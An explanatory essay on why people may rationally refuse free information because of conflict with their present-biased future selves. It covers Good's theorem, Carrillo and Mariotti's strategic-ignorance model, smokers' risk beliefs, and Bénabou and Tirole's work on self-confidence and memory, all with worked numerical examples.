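# Choosing not to learn because of conflict with one's future self

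## Why free information is normally worth having, and when a later self changes that

A person may turn down free, true and relevant information because she distrusts what she will do with it. Someone saving for a house might ask her bank to stop sending monthly statements because she expects that a healthy balance would tempt her to book a holiday. Economists use the term "strategic ignorance" for refusing free information because of how someone would act on it. That someone can be a rival or a business partner, but here it is the saver's later self. Economists and philosophers model her earlier and later selves as two decision-makers who may want different things or reason differently.

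People also avoid information out of dread, to escape guilt, or because finding out takes time and money. They could have these motives even if their present and future selves agreed perfectly. Without such motives, standard decision theory gives no reason to refuse information, as a theorem from the 1960s shows. A conflict between selves can justify ignorance only where it violates one of the theorem's conditions.

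### Good's theorem

The theorem is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the puzzle behind it to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked in 1957 why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more of the evidence, when one based on less is just as correct relative to the evidence it uses. Good replied that fuller evidence leads to better decisions in expectation. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, had proved a version earlier, in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that stayed unpublished for decades. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

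In Good's setting, an agent must choose one act from a list without knowing the state of the world. She judges each act by its expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by how probable she thinks each state is. Before choosing, she can observe a signal, meaning anything whose probability depends on the unknown state. Good showed that choosing after a free signal has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once, and a higher one if the signal might make another act better than her original choice.

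Write P(s) for the probability of state s and u(a, s) for the utility of act a in that state. Choosing now is worth

max_a Σ_s P(s) u(a, s)

and choosing after a signal with possible messages e is worth

Σ_e P(e) max_a Σ_s P(s | e) u(a, s).

To prove this, let a* be the best act without information. Whatever message arrives, a* is still available, so the best act given that message has at least as much expected utility as a* given that message. The same holds when we average over the messages. The average of a*'s expected utilities after each message equals its expected utility beforehand, because the probabilities P(s | e), weighted by P(e), add up to P(s). So the second expression is at least as large as the first. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy: a government that wants to maximise total income does at least as well by giving each state the regime that is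 best for it as by imposing any one of those regimes on the whole country.

Suppose an act yields +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while declining yields 0. Without further information, the agent should act, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she can first learn which outcome the act would have, she acts when it is good and declines when it is bad, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The value of information is the expected gain from having it before choosing, which here is 6 − 2 = 4.

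A less reliable signal is worth less. If a test gives the right answer 80% of the time in either state, she acts after a good report and declines after a bad one. Her expected utility is then 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4, a gain of 2. A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, since even after a bad report acting is no worse than declining. But no test has a negative expected value, provided the agent knows how reliable it is. A particular report can still mislead her, in which case she would have done better not to look.

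Skyrms explains the same result with a graph in *The Value of Knowledge*. The graph plots the value of the best available act against p, the probability of the good state. In the example, the line stays flat at 0 until p reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 10 at p = 1. A signal replaces the single belief p = 0.6 with a spread of possible beliefs that average 0.6. Because the line bends only upwards, its average height over the spread can never fall below its height at 0.6. Such a line is convex, and the theorem holds because the value of a rational choice is always convex in the agent's beliefs.

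The mathematician David Blackwell ranked one signal above another if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem and from every starting belief. This is equivalent to the lower signal being a garbling of the higher one, meaning that anyone could produce it from the higher signal by adding noise unrelated to the state. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give the example of a test that is right three times out of four. Two independent runs of the test rank above one, because a person with two results can ignore the second. The second run may still add nothing in a given problem. For example, someone who has to guess between two equally likely states is right three-quarters of the time with either one run or two. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, and proved the converse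 for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked, because each signal is more useful than the other for some decisions. But full revelation of the state ranks above every other signal, and every signal ranks above no information, which is Good's theorem.

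### What the proof takes for granted

The proof works only if the earlier self, who decides whether to look, is interchangeable with the later self, who picks the act. The later self must therefore share the earlier self's utilities and choose the act with the highest expected utility. She must update by conditionalization (Bayes' rule), so that her new probability for a state is her old probability for it given what she learned. The information must also change nothing except beliefs.

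Skyrms adds that the agent must be certain in advance that she will update and choose in this way, and he gives two examples of people who cannot be. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the worst available act. With perfect information about the +10/−10 act, both would decline it in the good state and take it in the bad one, for an expected utility of −4. An earlier self who could choose at once, without the information, would have an expected utility of 2. Faulty updating also has more ordinary forms than the prisoner's worm.

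Good's theorem assumes that information changes only beliefs. Ahmed and Salow read "free" as requiring no loss of money, time or opportunity, and they add that looking must not affect any event on which the success of an act depends. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, but the test used up the match. Information can also spoil the thing chosen. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would prefer the biography if she knew who the villain was, so she sensibly avoids the plot summary. One can reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading a fresh one. That seems right, but defending the theorem this way means conceding that looking changes which acts are available to her.

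The act of looking can also be evidence, apart from what the agent sees. The same work describes a reliable predictor who has filled two boxes. If she foresaw that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain before choosing a box, she put $1 in the black one. If she foresaw that he would not look, she put $2 in the white one. The rain has no bearing on what the boxes contain. He initially thinks the two predictions equally likely, so without looking he takes the white box, worth $1 on average. Once he has looked, he becomes confident that she foresaw it and takes the black box, which was worth 50 cents on average by his original probabilities.

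*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states the requirements more formally, as act-state independence, dynamic consistency and well-behaved prior probabilities. Act-state independence means that the agent's choice does not change the probabilities of the states. It often fails in games, where other players respond to what she does. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible decision rules for such agents.

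Dynamic consistency matters most for a conflict between selves. It means that an agent, once informed, carries out the plan she judged best beforehand. Before looking, she can plan an act for every possible message, and in the standard model the best such plan is worth as much as letting her informed self choose freely. One possible plan is to do a* whatever the message. If she can count on herself to follow it, looking cannot leave her worse off. But a later self with other aims may refuse to follow it, and the earlier self may then get less than the 2 she had without information.

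### Successive selves and present bias

No worm or predictor is necessary for two selves to disagree. It is enough that people care more about the present than about everything after it. Economists commonly express this by giving utility in successive periods the weights

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

where δ is an ordinary discount factor, at or a little below 1, and β is a number below 1 that shrinks everything except the current moment. This is present bias. If β were 1, a delay of one day would always cost the same proportion of value, whether the day was tomorrow or a year away, and the selves would never quarrel over timing. With β below 1, a one-day delay costs much more when it starts now.

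If β = 2/3 and δ = 1, someone choosing today between 10 units of utility on day 30 and 12 on day 31 discounts both, because both are in the future. She compares 6.7 with 8 and prefers to wait for the 12. On day 30, the 10 is immediate and keeps its full weight, while the 12 still counts as 8, so she takes the 10. Her preference reverses even though she has learned nothing new and made no mistake about the facts. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) surveys problems of this type and lists other sources of inconsistency, such as distorted weighting of probabilities.

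A gap of this size is enough to make free information harmful. Suppose the act worth +10 or −10 takes 3 units of effort immediately and later yields +13 in the good state or −7 in the bad one. For the earlier self, the effort and the result both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and she wants the act done whenever p is above 0.5. The later self gives the effort full weight but the result only two-thirds of its weight, so she acts only if 2/3 × (20p − 7) is greater than 3, which means p above 0.575.

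At p = 0.6 both selves favour the act, which is worth 2 to the earlier self, leaving out the common factor β. The earlier self is then offered a weak signal that is equally likely to raise p to 0.65 or lower it to 0.55. If the selves agreed, the signal would be harmless, because the act is worth 3 to her at 0.65 and 1 at 0.55, which still averages 2. But the present-biased later self doesn't act at 0.55, so the earlier self gets 3 half the time and 0 the other half. That averages 1.5, so she would do better to refuse the signal. Perfect information would still bring her 6, since even the later self acts when success is certain and declines when failure is certain.

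So the conflict makes only some information bad, and it breaks Blackwell's ranking. No information is now better than the weak signal and worse than full revelation, although the weak signal is a garbling of full revelation and no information is a garbling of both. In Skyrms's picture, the earlier self's line is no longer convex. It stays at 0 until p = 0.575, jumps to 1.5 and climbs from there. Someone whose belief is just above the jump can be made worse off by a small piece of news.

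### Foresight and binding

Whether the agent refuses the signal depends on whether she foresees this. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts her later selves' choices, whereas a naive agent expects them to follow her present wishes. The naive agent believes that every condition of Good's theorem holds, so she has no strategic reason to stay ignorant. She accepts the weak signal and gets 1.5 on average.

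He and Zhou trace these types to three described by the economist Robert Strotz. His spendthrift is the naive agent, who makes a new plan at every moment without noticing that her plans keep changing. The precommitter chooses a plan at the start and has the means to hold herself to it. The thrift is sophisticated but cannot bind herself, so she chooses the best plan she can, given that her later selves will disobey. She is modeled as a player in an intrapersonal game, in which each self chooses for itself while anticipating what later selves will do. The game is in equilibrium when no self would gain, by its own standards, from choosing differently. In the example, the sophisticated agent reasons backwards. She works out that her later self will give up below 0.575, so she turns down the signal.

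Foresight does not always leave a person better off. He and Zhou cite a 1999 result of O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which a present-biased agent chooses when to collect an immediate reward. The sophisticated agent tends to collect it too soon because she expects her later selves to give in before the best moment anyway, and by a long-run measure she can do worse than the naive one. He and Zhou doubt that any uniform standard can rank the types.

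Precommitment entered economics in 1956, in two unrelated articles. Thomas Schelling was writing about bargaining, where giving up options can make a threat believable. A general who burns the bridges behind his army, for example, shows the enemy that his army will stand and fight. Strotz was writing about consumers who want to impose their present intentions on a short-sighted later self. They precommit, in his sense, when they remove or penalise some of that later self's options.

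Strotz opened his article with the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose song draws sailors onto the rocks. Odysseus, forewarned, stops his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. Writers on self-control usually have the ropes in mind when they cite the story, but it contains two different remedies. The wax keeps information from the rowers, who could steer for the rocks at any time but never hear anything that would make them want to. Odysseus hears every word and wants to go, but the ropes prevent him from acting. In Homer the Sirens promise their listeners knowledge, so the rowers miss whatever the song might have taught them. Odysseus does not miss it, but while he is tied up he cannot act on anything else he might learn either, and the ropes hold only because his crew will not untie him when he begs.

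## Staying ignorant of risks so as not to overindulge

In the example of the unpleasant task, a weak signal made the earlier self worse off, but she would still have gained from learning the whole truth. With temptations, where the pleasure comes first and the harm later, she can be better off refusing even the whole truth. The standard model is from Carrillo and Mariotti's *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000). Their agent has time-inconsistent preferences and repeatedly decides whether to consume a good that affects her future welfare. At first she does not know how large the effect is. She can find out for free by sampling, but she cannot commit her later selves to any plan for consuming or learning.

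Carrillo and Dewatripont (2001), in *Promises, Promises…*, list strategic ignorance among several substitutes for direct commitment, alongside deadlines and hard-to-withdraw savings. They add that commitment devices are not always available.

### A drink and a leaflet

In this illustrative example, someone will have the chance to try a new drink this evening, and this morning she could read a leaflet that gives its exact risk. The drink brings 3 units of pleasure at once. With probability θ it later does 10 units of harm, so the expected harm, valued at the time of drinking, is 10θ. Her present bias β is 0.5.

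In the morning both the pleasure and the harm lie ahead, so β halves both, and she wants to have the drink only if 3 > 10θ, or θ < 0.3. In the evening β halves only the harm, so she drinks if 3 > 5θ, or θ < 0.6. If θ is between 0.3 and 0.6, she drinks in the evening even though in the morning she wanted not to.

Suppose she thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. If she doesn't read the leaflet, the evening self acts on the average, 0.65, and abstains, so the morning self gets 0. If the morning self reads it, the evening self still abstains at 0.9 but drinks at 0.4. The morning self values that drink at 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5, where 0.5 is the factor β that the earlier example left out. The drink happens half the time, so reading the leaflet is worth −0.25 to her, and she does better to leave it unread.

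Ignorance helps her because her evening self can't tell whether the risk is 0.9 or 0.4. Fear that it is 0.9 also keeps her evening self from drinking when it is 0.4. The leaflet would remove that fear when the risk is 0.4, which is when her morning self relies on it.

### Why the later self does not simply look

So far, nothing stops the evening self from reading the leaflet at the table, and it would like to. If θ turns out to be 0.4, the drink is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to the evening self. This happens half the time, so reading the leaflet gains it 0.5 on average. If there were only one evening, the morning self would have to throw the leaflet away to keep the evening self from reading it.

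Carrillo and Mariotti's agent faces the choice repeatedly, and that changes the calculation. Suppose the drink is on offer every evening and that each evening's self could read the leaflet, but none could make its successors forget it. A self that reads it and finds 0.4 will drink, and so will every self after it. The reader regards its successors' drinking just as the morning self regarded the evening's: each later evening costs it 0.25, before discounting by δ. It will therefore leave the leaflet alone if

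0.25 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.25 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.5,

which holds when δ is greater than 2/3. If a period is a day, anyone with ordinary patience passes that test easily. If it is ten years, many people might not.

The condition on δ depends on how bad the temptation is. If the 0.4 is replaced by 0.5, a drink in the milder case is worth only 0.5 to the self that has it but is a loss of 1 to each earlier self, so δ only has to exceed 1/3. With 0.35 instead, δ has to exceed 5/6. Ignorance is easiest to maintain when a habit's long-run harm is large compared with its immediate gain.

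Staying ignorant also depends on the present self trusting its successors. The calculation assumes that if the present self leaves the leaflet unread, later selves will too. If it expects tomorrow's self to read the leaflet anyway, refraining today protects nobody, so it may as well read now and gain 0.5. When δ is above 2/3, there are therefore two stable patterns, one in which nobody reads the leaflet and one in which the first self does. With δ at 0.9, every self gets 0 if nobody reads, while a first self that reads gets 0.5 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.75. Any self that expected its successor to read would still read, even though it would be better off if nobody did.

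Carrillo and Mariotti describe the general version of the first pattern. They use Markov perfect equilibrium, an equilibrium of the intrapersonal game in which each self's choice depends only on what still matters for payoffs, which here is the current belief about the harm. The choices must be in equilibrium at every possible belief. They show that learning can stop early in such an equilibrium, with each self declining at some beliefs to sample further and acting on what it has, and that every equilibrium where this happens strictly Pareto dominates the one with complete learning. This means that all the selves are better off by their own standards, whatever the current beliefs.

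This result is stronger than what most forms of self-control achieve. Carrillo and Dewatripont point out that a promise benefits the self that makes it but harms the later self that has to keep it. Ignorance also harms the later self in the one-evening example, because the evening self would have gained 0.5 from looking. When the choice recurs, each self gives up its own 0.5 but gains more from its successors' restraint. Even so, a person may not reach the better equilibrium. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2021) builds on the same model and treats coordinating one's selves as a real problem for people who gather information on their own.

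The Markov restriction matters here too, because it rules out personal rules that treat a single lapse as a precedent. Suppose the selves know that θ is 0.4 but follow the rule "abstain as long as nobody has ever drunk, and drink every evening once somebody has". A self that breaks the rule gains 1 now and loses 0.5 on every later evening, so it keeps the rule if δ is above 2/3. This is the same threshold as before, because the gain and the losses have both doubled. Someone who could live by that rule might read the leaflet without harm. The argument for ignorance therefore applies to people who aren't already deterred by the fear that one lapse will lead to more.

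### What happens if there is a last self

Ignorance can sustain itself only if each self has a later self to protect. Suppose the drink will be on sale for ten evenings. On the tenth, the self has no later self to protect, so it reads the leaflet and gains 0.5. The ninth self foresees this. Leaving the leaflet unread would not keep the tenth self ignorant, so the ninth self reads it too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first evening. With δ equal to 1, the first self reads the leaflet and expects 0.5 − 9 × 0.25 = −1.75, although ten evenings of ignorance would have been worth 0. Reading is not a mistake, because no later self would have stayed ignorant.

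The unravelling starts from a known last date, but people seldom know which evening will be the last. If the drink might disappear from the shops after any given evening with probability 0.1, each self gives later evenings 0.9 times the weight they would otherwise have. People can then stay ignorant if 0.9 × δ is above 2/3, so a δ of 0.95 is more than enough. But a fixed end, such as the final night of a holiday, makes this kind of restraint fragile long before that date.

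Brocas and Carrillo (2000), in *The value of information when preferences are dynamically inconsistent*, review irreversible investments where information arrives whether or not the agent looks for it. She may invest early even though she expects to lose money, because if she waited, her later self would use the new information against her present wishes. This case also has several equilibria, and whether she avoids these losing investments depends on how much she trusts her future behaviour.

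### When it is better to know

Staying ignorant makes sense under two conditions. The later self must abstain if uninformed, and in the cases where information would lead it to consume, the average harm must be more than the earlier self would accept. Mariotti and colleagues express these conditions using two thresholds for θ. The person abstains above the higher threshold, but would be better off abstaining above the lower one. In the drink example the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.3, so the expected θ must be above 0.6, and the expected θ given that θ is below 0.6 must be above 0.3. The table applies this test to four sets of beliefs, for a single evening and a morning self who decides whether to read.

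| Possible values of θ | Average θ | Uninformed evening self | Value to morning self, unread | Value to morning self, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.65 | abstains | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 or 0.7, equally likely | 0.55 | drinks | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 (30%) or 0.9 (70%) | 0.66 | abstains | 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.1 (10%), 0.4 (30%) or 0.9 (60%) | 0.67 | abstains | 0 | −0.05 |

In the second row, she would drink if she didn't read the leaflet. Reading it can only stop her, which it does when θ is 0.7, so the leaflet is worth a full unit. In this model, someone who expects to eat the cake whatever happens has no strategic reason to avoid learning how unhealthy it is. If she skips the calorie label to enjoy the cake with an easier mind, she is using ignorance to indulge rather than to restrain herself.

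In the third row, the drink may be nearly harmless, in which case both selves would want it, but ignorance would make her miss it. In the last row, ignorance makes her give up a harmless pleasure one time in ten and avoid a harmful one three times in ten, which leaves her slightly better off. Strategic ignorance can therefore be sensible and still deprive people of things that would have been good for them.

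Mariotti and colleagues work through a case that gives some idea of how much is at stake in refusing information. A person can consume on two dates. Each time she gains 1 and, with probability θ, loses 3 later. Her β is 0.5 and δ is 1, which puts the thresholds at 2/3 and 1/2. She thinks every risk between some lower limit and 1 is equally likely. If the lower limit is just under 1/3, she consumes when uninformed, and full information is worth about 0.5 to her. Once the limit passes 1/3, she abstains when uninformed and full information becomes harmful, but the loss never exceeds about 0.08, even with the limit at 1/2. In this family of cases, she can lose six times as much by refusing information mistakenly as she can gain by refusing it correctly. Other distributions would give other ratios, but someone who is unsure whether her present beliefs lead her to abstain has good reason to get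 the information.

These examples also assume an all-or-nothing choice. When the later self chooses an amount, whether learning is worthwhile depends on how strongly that self reacts to news. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2024) models a researcher who decides what to investigate and a decision-maker who acts on the results. Each wants the decision to be close to a target that depends on the facts, but they weigh the facts differently, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the target. The researcher chooses to learn nothing if he expects an excessive response. With only one unknown fact, this happens when the decision would move more than twice as far as he would like. If he would like it to move by 1 and it moves by 3, he ends up 2 away from his target, whereas without the news he would have been 1 away. An extension applies the model to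 a single person whose preferences may change between learning and deciding, and finds that being naive about the change can be an advantage.

For the drinker, ignorance of a risk can protect abstention, but it is much less useful for keeping her drinking moderate. A present-biased person reacts too weakly to news of later harm because she counts only part of it. If the harm is proportional to the amount, each further sip brings less pleasure than the last, and she will drink something whatever she learns, then her earlier self always wants her to know the risk, since even a weak reaction moves her drinking in the right direction.

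The later self overreacts to news about the pleasure. If the pleasure is proportional to the amount drunk and the harm grows with the square of that amount, learning that the drink is delicious affects how much she drinks 1/β times as strongly as the earlier self would like. When β is below 0.5, the effect is more than twice as strong as it should be from the earlier self's point of view, and the earlier self would prefer her never to find out how good the drink tastes.

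### When tasting is the only way to learn

Many people discover how badly alcohol or gambling affects them only by drinking or gambling, so staying ignorant means never starting. *Self-Control, Moderate Consumption and Craving* analyses an agent who partially learns how harmful consumption is each time he consumes.

 By fear of overconsuming indefinitely, he may decide to abstain after some periods, even though moderate consumption would always have been better than none.

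The second row of the table shows how this can happen. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, there is no leaflet, and one evening's drinking reveals which it is. At the average θ of 0.55, a single drink is worth 3 − 0.5 × 5.5 = 0.25 to the self that has it, so that self would drink if doing so did not affect later choices. But half the time it would discover that θ is 0.4, and all its successors would then drink every evening, at an expected loss to it of 0.25 for each of those evenings. If δ is above 1/2 and it trusts its successors to abstain as long as they remain ignorant, it abstains too. It would prefer to drink once and never again, but its successors would keep drinking if θ turned out to be 0.4.

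So a person can rationally avoid even a first taste of something that she would choose to have once. *Self-Control, Moderate Consumption and Craving* offers this as a reason why dieters, former smokers and gamblers follow strict rules such as total abstention. The explanation does not assume that the good is addictive in the usual sense, but it is hard to tell apart from one based on addiction by watching behaviour, since someone who fears addiction would also refuse the first cigarette.

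### False alarms and what smokers believe

Brocas and Carrillo conclude that strategic ignorance should systematically bias the payoffs people perceive, because people stop learning at some beliefs and continue at others. A version of the drink example with gradual sampling shows how this bias can arise in someone who reasons correctly.

Suppose θ is 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.9 with probability 0.3. The average is 0.55, so without more information the evening self would drink. The morning self can read case histories of earlier drinkers, one at a time and for free, and each shows whether that drinker came to harm. If the first one did, Bayes' rule raises her estimate of θ to about 0.65. The evening self will now abstain, so she stops reading, because further cases could only lead it to drink after all. If the first drinker was unharmed, her estimate falls to 0.43. She reads on because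 the evening self would otherwise drink, and more cases might still stop it, as three cases of harm in a row would.

She therefore corrects false reassurance but not false alarms. Imagine a hundred people doing this with separate sets of cases when θ is really 0.4. About forty meet a harmed drinker first and stop, believing that the risk is about 0.65. Some of the others stop later, after a run of bad cases, and the rest keep reading until they learn the true risk. Those who stop overestimate the risk, so they abstain and never discover the error. If θ is really 0.9, nearly everyone stops with too low an estimate, but this does them no harm because they abstain anyway. The errors cancel out over both possibilities, as they must for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule from correct starting odds, but for a moderately harmful good taken on its own, the estimates are too high on average.

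If the model is right, people who abstain from smoking should often overestimate how dangerous it is, while smokers should have fairly accurate beliefs, because their earlier selves had good reason to keep learning about the risks. In 1990 the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported that smokers and nonsmokers alike greatly overestimated a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer. The nonsmokers' error fits the model, but it is harder to explain with the model why smokers made the same error, and harder still to explain why they smoked despite it.

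Later work casts doubt on the measure. *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, a study led by Jon Krosnick, used three national surveys to compare beliefs about absolute risk (a smoker's chance of lung cancer) with beliefs about relative risk (how many times greater that chance is than a nonsmoker's). The data covered more than 13,000 American adults, according to Stanford News' *Many Americans still underestimate the risks of smoking, Stanford scholars say*. Most current smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked considerably underestimated the relative risk. This is compatible with Viscusi's result, because someone who puts the chance of lung cancer at 40% for smokers and 20% for everyone else greatly overestimates both but thinks that smoking only doubles the risk.

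The study also found that beliefs about relative risk were correlated with starting and quitting smoking in the expected direction, whereas beliefs about absolute risk were not. If exaggerated fears were keeping people from smoking, people who had never smoked should overestimate the relative risk, but even they underestimated it. The correlation between these beliefs and smoking fits the model's assumption that perceived harm deters people, although smokers may also play down a risk because they already take it.

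Smokers' own underestimates of the risk are even harder to explain as self-discipline. Mariotti and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Hurwitz and Sade that smokers do not expect to die earlier than nonsmokers do. When a life insurance policy pays out, smokers are also less likely than nonsmokers to take a lump sum, although expecting to die early would be a reason to take one. A person whose present beliefs lead her to smoke fits the second row of the table, where the earlier self wants all the information she can get. If smokers avoid the facts, they probably do so for comfort, and many may never have learned how large the difference in risk is.

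None of these surveys recorded whether anyone had turned information down, and nonsmokers may have picked up their beliefs from health campaigns without choosing what to learn. The surveys can show that the predicted bias is missing from one well-studied habit, but for a direct test, researchers would have to offer people the facts and record who refuses them and what they do next.

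## Avoiding discouraging news so as to keep working

The drinker leaves the leaflet unread because fear of a high risk restrains her later self. When a present-biased person is working, she tends to give up too early, as with the unpleasant task, and hope of success, rather than fear, keeps her going. She may then want to avoid discouraging news, such as a teacher's frank opinion or her score on a practice test.

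Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, built on Carrillo and Mariotti's model to explain why people value confidence in their own abilities. Their agent can take on a project that requires effort at one date and, if it succeeds, brings a benefit at the next. She is unsure of her ability θ, which is the probability of success, and chooses how much to find out about it before the effort is due. Bénabou and Tirole note that temptations like the drink have the same form if abstaining counts as the effort and the lost pleasure as its downside. In both cases, the later self makes too little effort, and the earlier self wants it to believe that effort is worthwhile.

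### A novel and an editor's opinion

In this example, someone plans to spend the winter writing a novel. The writing takes 4 units of effort, and the novel has probability θ of being published, which would later bring her 10 units of benefit. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1. In autumn she could send a sample chapter to an editor, who would tell her exactly what θ is.

In autumn she wants the book written if 10θ > 4, which means θ > 0.4. In winter β halves only the reward, so she writes only if 5θ > 4, which means θ > 0.8. If she believes that θ is between 0.4 and 0.8, she doesn't write the book in winter, even though she wanted it written in autumn.

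Suppose she thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.95. If she doesn't ask the editor, her winter self acts on the average, 0.825, and writes, which has an expected value of 0.5 × (8.25 − 4) = 2.125 to her autumn self. If she does ask, she writes only when θ is 0.95, and the expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 × (9.5 − 4) = 1.375. Asking lowers that value by 0.75 because half the time she would hear that θ is 0.7 and stop.

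The ranking reverses if θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, because ignorance can only protect motivation that she already has. The average of 0.7 is too low to get the winter self to work, so ignorance is worth 0. She would write the book if the editor told her that θ is 0.9, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × (9 − 4) = 1.25.

Hope can also keep her working on a book she ought to abandon. Suppose θ is 0.2 with probability 0.1, 0.7 with probability 0.2 and 0.95 with probability 0.7. The average is again 0.825, so she writes if she doesn't ask. If she asks, there is a one in ten chance that the editor's answer will stop her from writing a book she ought to abandon, a gain of 0.1 × 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 0.1. But there is a one in five chance that it will discourage her from writing a worthwhile one, a loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 0.3. The loss is larger, so she does better not to ask. Bénabou and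 Tirole also divide the value of information into a gain from avoiding overconfidence and a loss from discouragement. If β were 1, the two selves would have the same threshold and there would be no loss, as Good's theorem requires.

The winter self, like the drinker's evening self, would still want the information. With θ at 0.7 or 0.95, learning it would raise the winter self's expected payoff from 0.125 to 0.375. The plan therefore works only if advice is unavailable by winter, perhaps because the editor takes months to reply.

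### Whose confidence is at risk

Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person prefers not to know her ability, so does anyone more confident. By "more confident" they mean that the more favourable a value of θ is, the more probability she gives it relative to the other person. The writer in the last example is twice as likely to hear 0.7 as 0.2. A more confident writer might give 0.2 a probability of 0.05, 0.7 a probability of 0.15 and 0.95 a probability of 0.8, which makes her three times as likely to hear 0.7 as 0.2. If she gets bad news, it is therefore more likely to be 0.7, which would stop her when she should go on.

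But asking hurts her less than it hurts the less confident writer (0.175 on balance, compared with 0.2), because she is less likely to get bad news. A writer who is certain that θ is above 0.8 can ignore the editor, since no answer would change what she does. A writer too pessimistic to start has nothing to lose by asking, so she seeks feedback and may even choose difficult tests in the hope of a result that restores her confidence.

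Bénabou and Tirole use the model to explain self-handicapping, in which people damage their own performance. Suppose the novelist who thinks θ is 0.7 or 0.95 has to enter a story competition in autumn, and a proper attempt would reveal her ability. She could write the entry in one night, so that she would learn nothing about her ability from a poor result. She would accept a loss of up to 0.75 to do so.

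In experiments that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people with fragile self-confidence chose to take drugs that impair performance before an intelligence test. This fits the model but doesn't establish the motive, because a handicap also gives people an excuse to offer others. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that people handicap themselves more in public, and that the model covers only what people do for their own benefit.

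Psychologists have not settled whether people with high or low self-esteem protect it more. A companion survey, *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2001), argues that the model predicts this ambiguity, because how much someone values ignorance first rises and then falls as her confidence grows. It suggests that researchers instead test whether people with a stronger bias towards immediate rewards avoid feedback more. That seems a better test of the theory, since someone could protect her self-esteem for many reasons unrelated to motivation.

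### Forgetting the bad news

People often receive feedback they didn't ask for, but they can influence what they remember of it by throwing away a letter, dwelling on praise or avoiding anyone who might remind them of a failure. Bénabou and Tirole show that if an earlier self could make a trusting later self believe anything, it would have that self believe θ was 1/β times its true value. With β at 0.5, the novelist would want her winter self to think its chances were twice as good as they are, which would exactly cancel its present bias.

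But the later self knows its own habits. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the agent receives bad news with probability 1 − q and no news, which is a good sign, with probability q. She then chooses the probability λ of remembering any bad news, possibly at some cost. She can lose memories but cannot invent them. If her later self remembers no bad news, it uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that there was none:

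q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

If she remembers no bad news and never forgets it, the probability that she received none is 1. If she always forgets bad news, that probability is q, the same as before she consulted her memory, so remembering none gives her no reason to be more confident.

Suppose now that the editor sends the novelist any criticisms he has without being asked. θ is 0.7 if he has criticisms and 0.95 if he has none, and the two cases are equally likely. If she always forgets criticism, her winter self puts θ at 0.825 and writes, just as she would if the editor had never read her work.

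If the probability of criticism is 0.7 instead, the same habit leads her winter self to put θ at 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.775 and never write, even when the editor had no criticisms. With a faithful memory she would write the book three times in ten, which is worth 0.825 to her autumn self, so before hearing from the editor she would want to remember whatever came. But if she can forget at will, her memory won't stay faithful. As long as her winter self trusted it, she would want to forget each critical letter once it arrived, because from her point of view in autumn the book is worth writing even at θ = 0.7. Her winter self knows this, so she doesn't trust her memory, and she gets 0.

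Someone in this position gains by making discouraging news harder to forget. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down any fact that went against his conclusions because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

When overconfidence is also a danger, honesty and denial can both be stable habits. Suppose criticism means that θ is 0.4, its absence means that θ is 1, and the two are equally likely. The effort of writing will turn out to be 3 with probability 0.4 or 4.8 with probability 0.6, and the novelist finds out which only in winter. If she remembers criticism, she won't write at either level of effort.

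If her winter self trusts its memory, forgetting criticism would lead it to write at both costs. Before multiplying by β, the autumn self would gain 4 − 3 = 1 at the low cost and lose 0.8 at the high one, an average loss of 0.08, so she chooses to remember. If her winter self expects her to forget all criticism, it puts θ at 0.7 and writes only at the low cost. Forgetting then brings an average gain of 0.4, so she forgets. Beforehand, honesty is worth 1.48 to her and denial only 0.8. But if she is in the habit of denial, remembering a single criticism would make things worse, because her later self would still distrust a memory with no criticism in it.

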